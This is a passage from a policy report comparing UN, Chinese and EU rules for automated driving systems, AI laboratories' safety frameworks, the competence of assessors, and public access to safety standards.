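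The other objection is that a standard requiring the fused design in HySAFE-AI could benefit NVIDIA, whose engineers proposed it and whose platform is similar. NVIDIA's customers would have little to change, while a competitor with a different safeguard might have to start again. This doesn't make the design bad, but it is a reason to ask for evidence from outside NVIDIA.

Pitale and colleagues suggest working with standards bodies on guidance for hybrid architectures, to appear "as technical reports or specifications", rather than asking for such a mandate. Only a specification can contain requirements, but a report seems right for now because the fused design still lacks a published test and a stated fallback. The committee could describe that design alongside the Simplex architecture and others, with the known weaknesses of each.

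The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The statistical argument supports rules about what surrounds the model, such as a separate sensor or a fallback, but gives no reason to regulate the layers inside it. The objection about pace applies mostly to rules about those layers. A clause requiring the emergency stop to work when the model's computer fails would still apply if one kind of network replaced another. Before making any such clause mandatory, a committee could ask two makers with different designs to show that both can meet it. If only one can, the clause is probably too specific to that maker's product.

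### The UN rules for automated driving

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for fully automated driving in two texts with the same technical requirements, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement and does not bind carmakers directly. Each country in the agreement is expected to begin adopting all or part of the regulation into national law, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency. A country that finds it cannot do so must tell the forum why. The United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles, is party to the agreement.

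UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement by which authorities approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, settles conflicting reports about when the regulation starts. It is adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, and it enters into force on the day of adoption, so it cannot apply before the end of January 2027.

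The rules are mostly goal-based and process-based. The system has to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Besides the audited safety management and monitoring after release, the maker has to submit a safety case. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the texts rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report on the regulatory website GlobalAutoRegs. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise notes that the rules set no single performance limit.

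This leaves authorities with a difficult comparison to make. One authority might compare a car with average drivers, who include drunk and exhausted people, while another might compare it with an alert professional. The forum is preparing a non-binding interpretation document to make such readings more consistent. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers the structure of a safety case and the thresholds for reporting incidents.

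Very little of this covers the model's internals. The nearest provision is in a proposed amendment of June 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It calls for the maker to describe how the system responds to failures, including through fallback operation, redundancy and diverse systems, and to state the limits of each simulation tool. An assessor could learn from this that the car has a second braking system, but not what the driving model consists of. NHTSA's outline of the regulation doesn't list a description of the model's structure either. A maker can still put an architecture file in its safety case, and an authority might insist on one if it finds the argument unconvincing without it.

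The rules took about ten years to write, and revising them will also be slow. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group's proposed timetable includes at least two rounds of amendments, with the final drafts due by January 2029.

### China's mandatory standard

China published its own safety standard for autonomous driving systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and the industry ministry announced it the following week. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. It covers Level 3 systems, which require a person to take over when asked, and Level 4 systems, which do not. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard excludes automated parking.

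This standard has direct legal force. Nobody may make, sell or import a vehicle that fails a mandatory Chinese standard, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). (The author of this online guide compiled it with the help of language models and warns that it is not authoritative.)

The ministry describes three layers: the maker must manage safety throughout the product's life and keep a safety file, the system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver, and inspectors review the file and run confirmation tests. The ministry states that the standard covers the core of the UN regulation and adds detail. Some of that detail is prescriptive. For example, if the driver of a Level 3 car ignores a request to take over, the car must be able to change lanes on its way to a safe condition. An inspector can test this on a track by having the driver ignore the request.

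None of the three layers, as the ministry describes them, concerns the inside of the model. Two other Chinese drafts come closer, one on developing end-to-end models and one on testing driving systems built around them. They are among six documents on AI in vehicles that a national committee opened for comment on 10 November 2026. Of the laws and drafts discussed here, only these two single out end-to-end models. They also have the least legal force, because China classes them as guiding documents, though a permit or contract could still require compliance.

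China is also considering enforcement that does not depend on understanding the model. Under a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, the manufacturer or importer would be held responsible for traffic violations that occur while a car is in automated mode. A company that claimed another cause would have to prove it. Authorities could also order the company to suspend a risky function. But penalties work best for frequent, minor violations. They come too late to prevent a rare fatal one, so they cannot replace an assessment before sale.

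### Why EU law treats a lift and a car differently

The EU AI Act sets broad duties for high-risk systems, such as managing risks and keeping logs, and relies on harmonised standards for the detail. European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a maker who follows it meets the duties it covers. A maker may instead show compliance itself without following the standard.

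The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. A main reason was that the standards were late.

Harmonised standards could cover some of a model's internal structure, since the EU AI Act requires technical documentation to explain how a system's components fit together. But they would apply directly only to products in Section A of Annex I, which in the original Act included lifts and medical devices, and not to cars or aircraft.

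According to recital 49 of the Act, the EU made this division to avoid interfering with existing authorities and approval procedures. A vehicle authority approves a car type before sale, and an aviation authority does the same for an aircraft. A separate AI assessment of a braking system could contradict the vehicle authority's assessment. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under the vehicle and aviation laws, so those requirements can still influence these products, but only when the rules change.

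The EU already has such rules for fully automated vehicles. Because these systems are so complex, the rules supplement tests with documents in which the maker shows that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its life (EUR-Lex). A July 2021 working draft of the annexes listed an "outline software architecture" among the contents of the maker's file (European Commission, 2021). Like Annex IV of the AI Act, this heading doesn't specify how detailed the description must be.

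### Safety standards and the AI laboratories' frameworks

Committees could also learn from rules that AI companies have written for themselves. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by the University of Oxford, compares international risk management standards with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. In these frameworks, a company states which abilities would make a model dangerous and what it would do if a model had them. The thresholds are of no use for a robot because they concern risks such as help with biological weapons, but a standard for robots may be able to use the same format.

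According to the memo, standards have a mature vocabulary and a systematic process that requires an organisation to justify its limits and check whether its safeguards work. But standards are often abstract and slow to revise. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and IEC's review intervals range from three to twelve years. The companies' frameworks are more concrete and easier to update, but they often don't make clear what "risk" means, why a threshold was chosen, or what a test result implies about the severity and likelihood of harm.

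The criticism that standards are too abstract applies to some more than others, while slowness is a more general problem. Ziosi and colleagues mainly examined general documents such as ISO 31000, which any organisation can use, but the standard for the guillotine's controls sets a maximum failure rate per hour. The memo itself cites aviation's limit of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

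The recommendations follow the stages of risk management. The examples here are invented and apply them to the warehouse robot:

| Stage | Recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Make top managers responsible, separate oversight from management, and protect people who report problems | An engineer can report a near miss without going through the project manager |
| Criteria | Justify each limit and tie it to severity and likelihood | Explain why one injury in a million hours is acceptable |
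| Identification | Show how the process finds new risks as well as known ones | Search near misses for causes missing from the catalogue |
| Analysis | Combine several methods and state what triggers a deeper look | A newly missed posture triggers tests of similar postures |
| Evaluation | Decide in advance what each result will lead to | More than five missed dummies in 1,000 trials stops the release |
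| Treatment | Justify the safeguards and assess the risk that remains | Report that the scanner does not cover waist height |

The evaluation row may be the most useful for engineered products. Meta's framework, for instance, ties its thresholds to decisions to stop development, withhold release or release. A maker that commits to such decisions before testing has less room to explain away a bad result just before a launch. A rule from ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical devices, would in turn suit retrained models. It lets a maker reuse the analysis of a similar device only after systematically examining what the differences could change.

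The comparison covers documents as they stood in 2025, and companies may do more internally than they publish. It can show that a rule is clearer, but because it doesn't measure accidents, it can't show that the rule makes anyone safer.

### Who assesses the product

Assessing a safety case takes more expertise than assessing a brake test. The draft of UN Regulation 185 includes a paragraph on the competence of approval authorities. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland asked whether the paragraph also applied to authorities that only accept approvals from abroad, and the British representative replied that it applied only to those that grant them. This is reasonable, because only the granting authority examines the vehicle. But one weak authority can then let a flawed vehicle into many countries, and a manufacturer with a poor safety case has a reason to apply there.

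In China, a research report by 赵, 崔 and 刘 (2026) lists insufficient regulatory capacity and uneven enforcement between regions among the obstacles to wider use of automated driving. The carmaker Changan and the driving technology company Horizon supported the report. Both would gain from uniform treatment, but they also deal with these regulators regularly, so the complaint deserves some weight. Local rules already differ. Shanghai requires one remote safety officer per test vehicle by default and can permit one for every three, while Jiangmen's default is one for every three.

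Regulators could test assessors' competence by giving them a safety case with planted errors. The depot study's mistake about how far a van travels in 3 seconds would be a realistic example. If one assessor finds such an error 60% of the time, at least one of two assessors working separately would find it 84% of the time, provided that their chances of missing it are independent. Publishing the results by organisation would make lenient assessors easier to identify.

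### Who can read the rules, and who writes them

Outsiders can find mistakes only in rules that they can read. The UN texts are free online, and so are many Chinese standards, but ISO and IEC sell most of theirs. The price matters little to a carmaker, but a small robot firm may need a dozen documents that refer to one another, and a researcher or accident victim may not be able to check the standards a maker claims to have followed. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had been wrong to refuse access to four harmonised standards on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law and the public has an overriding interest in seeing them. The same reasoning seems to apply to harmonised standards on AI. However, standards bodies get part of their income from sales, so free access would require other funding.

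Industry often writes the first draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the carmakers' association OICA prepared the UN forum's proposed guidance on AI in vehicles with the secretariat's support and presented it in September 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists a paper that OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA submitted in December 2025 to clarify the statement on AI in the draft driving regulation. Governments also compete for influence. *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, credits China with leading the drafting of the regulation's core contents and submitting dozens of proposals.

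None of this shows that the texts favour their drafters, who may know the subject best. According to GlobalAutoRegs, delegates had also downgraded the AI text from a "resolution" to a "guidance document" by early 2024 because it was not mature enough, and Canada and the European Commission saw no need to endorse it.

Outsiders can follow this dispute because the UN forum publishes its proposals and session reports. In ISO and IEC committees, working drafts and comments usually circulate only among members. These committees could, with little effort, publish each drafter's employer, the comments received and the reasons for rejecting them. If a clause on architecture matched one company's product, a competitor or researcher could then find out who proposed it and what evidence the committee had seen.
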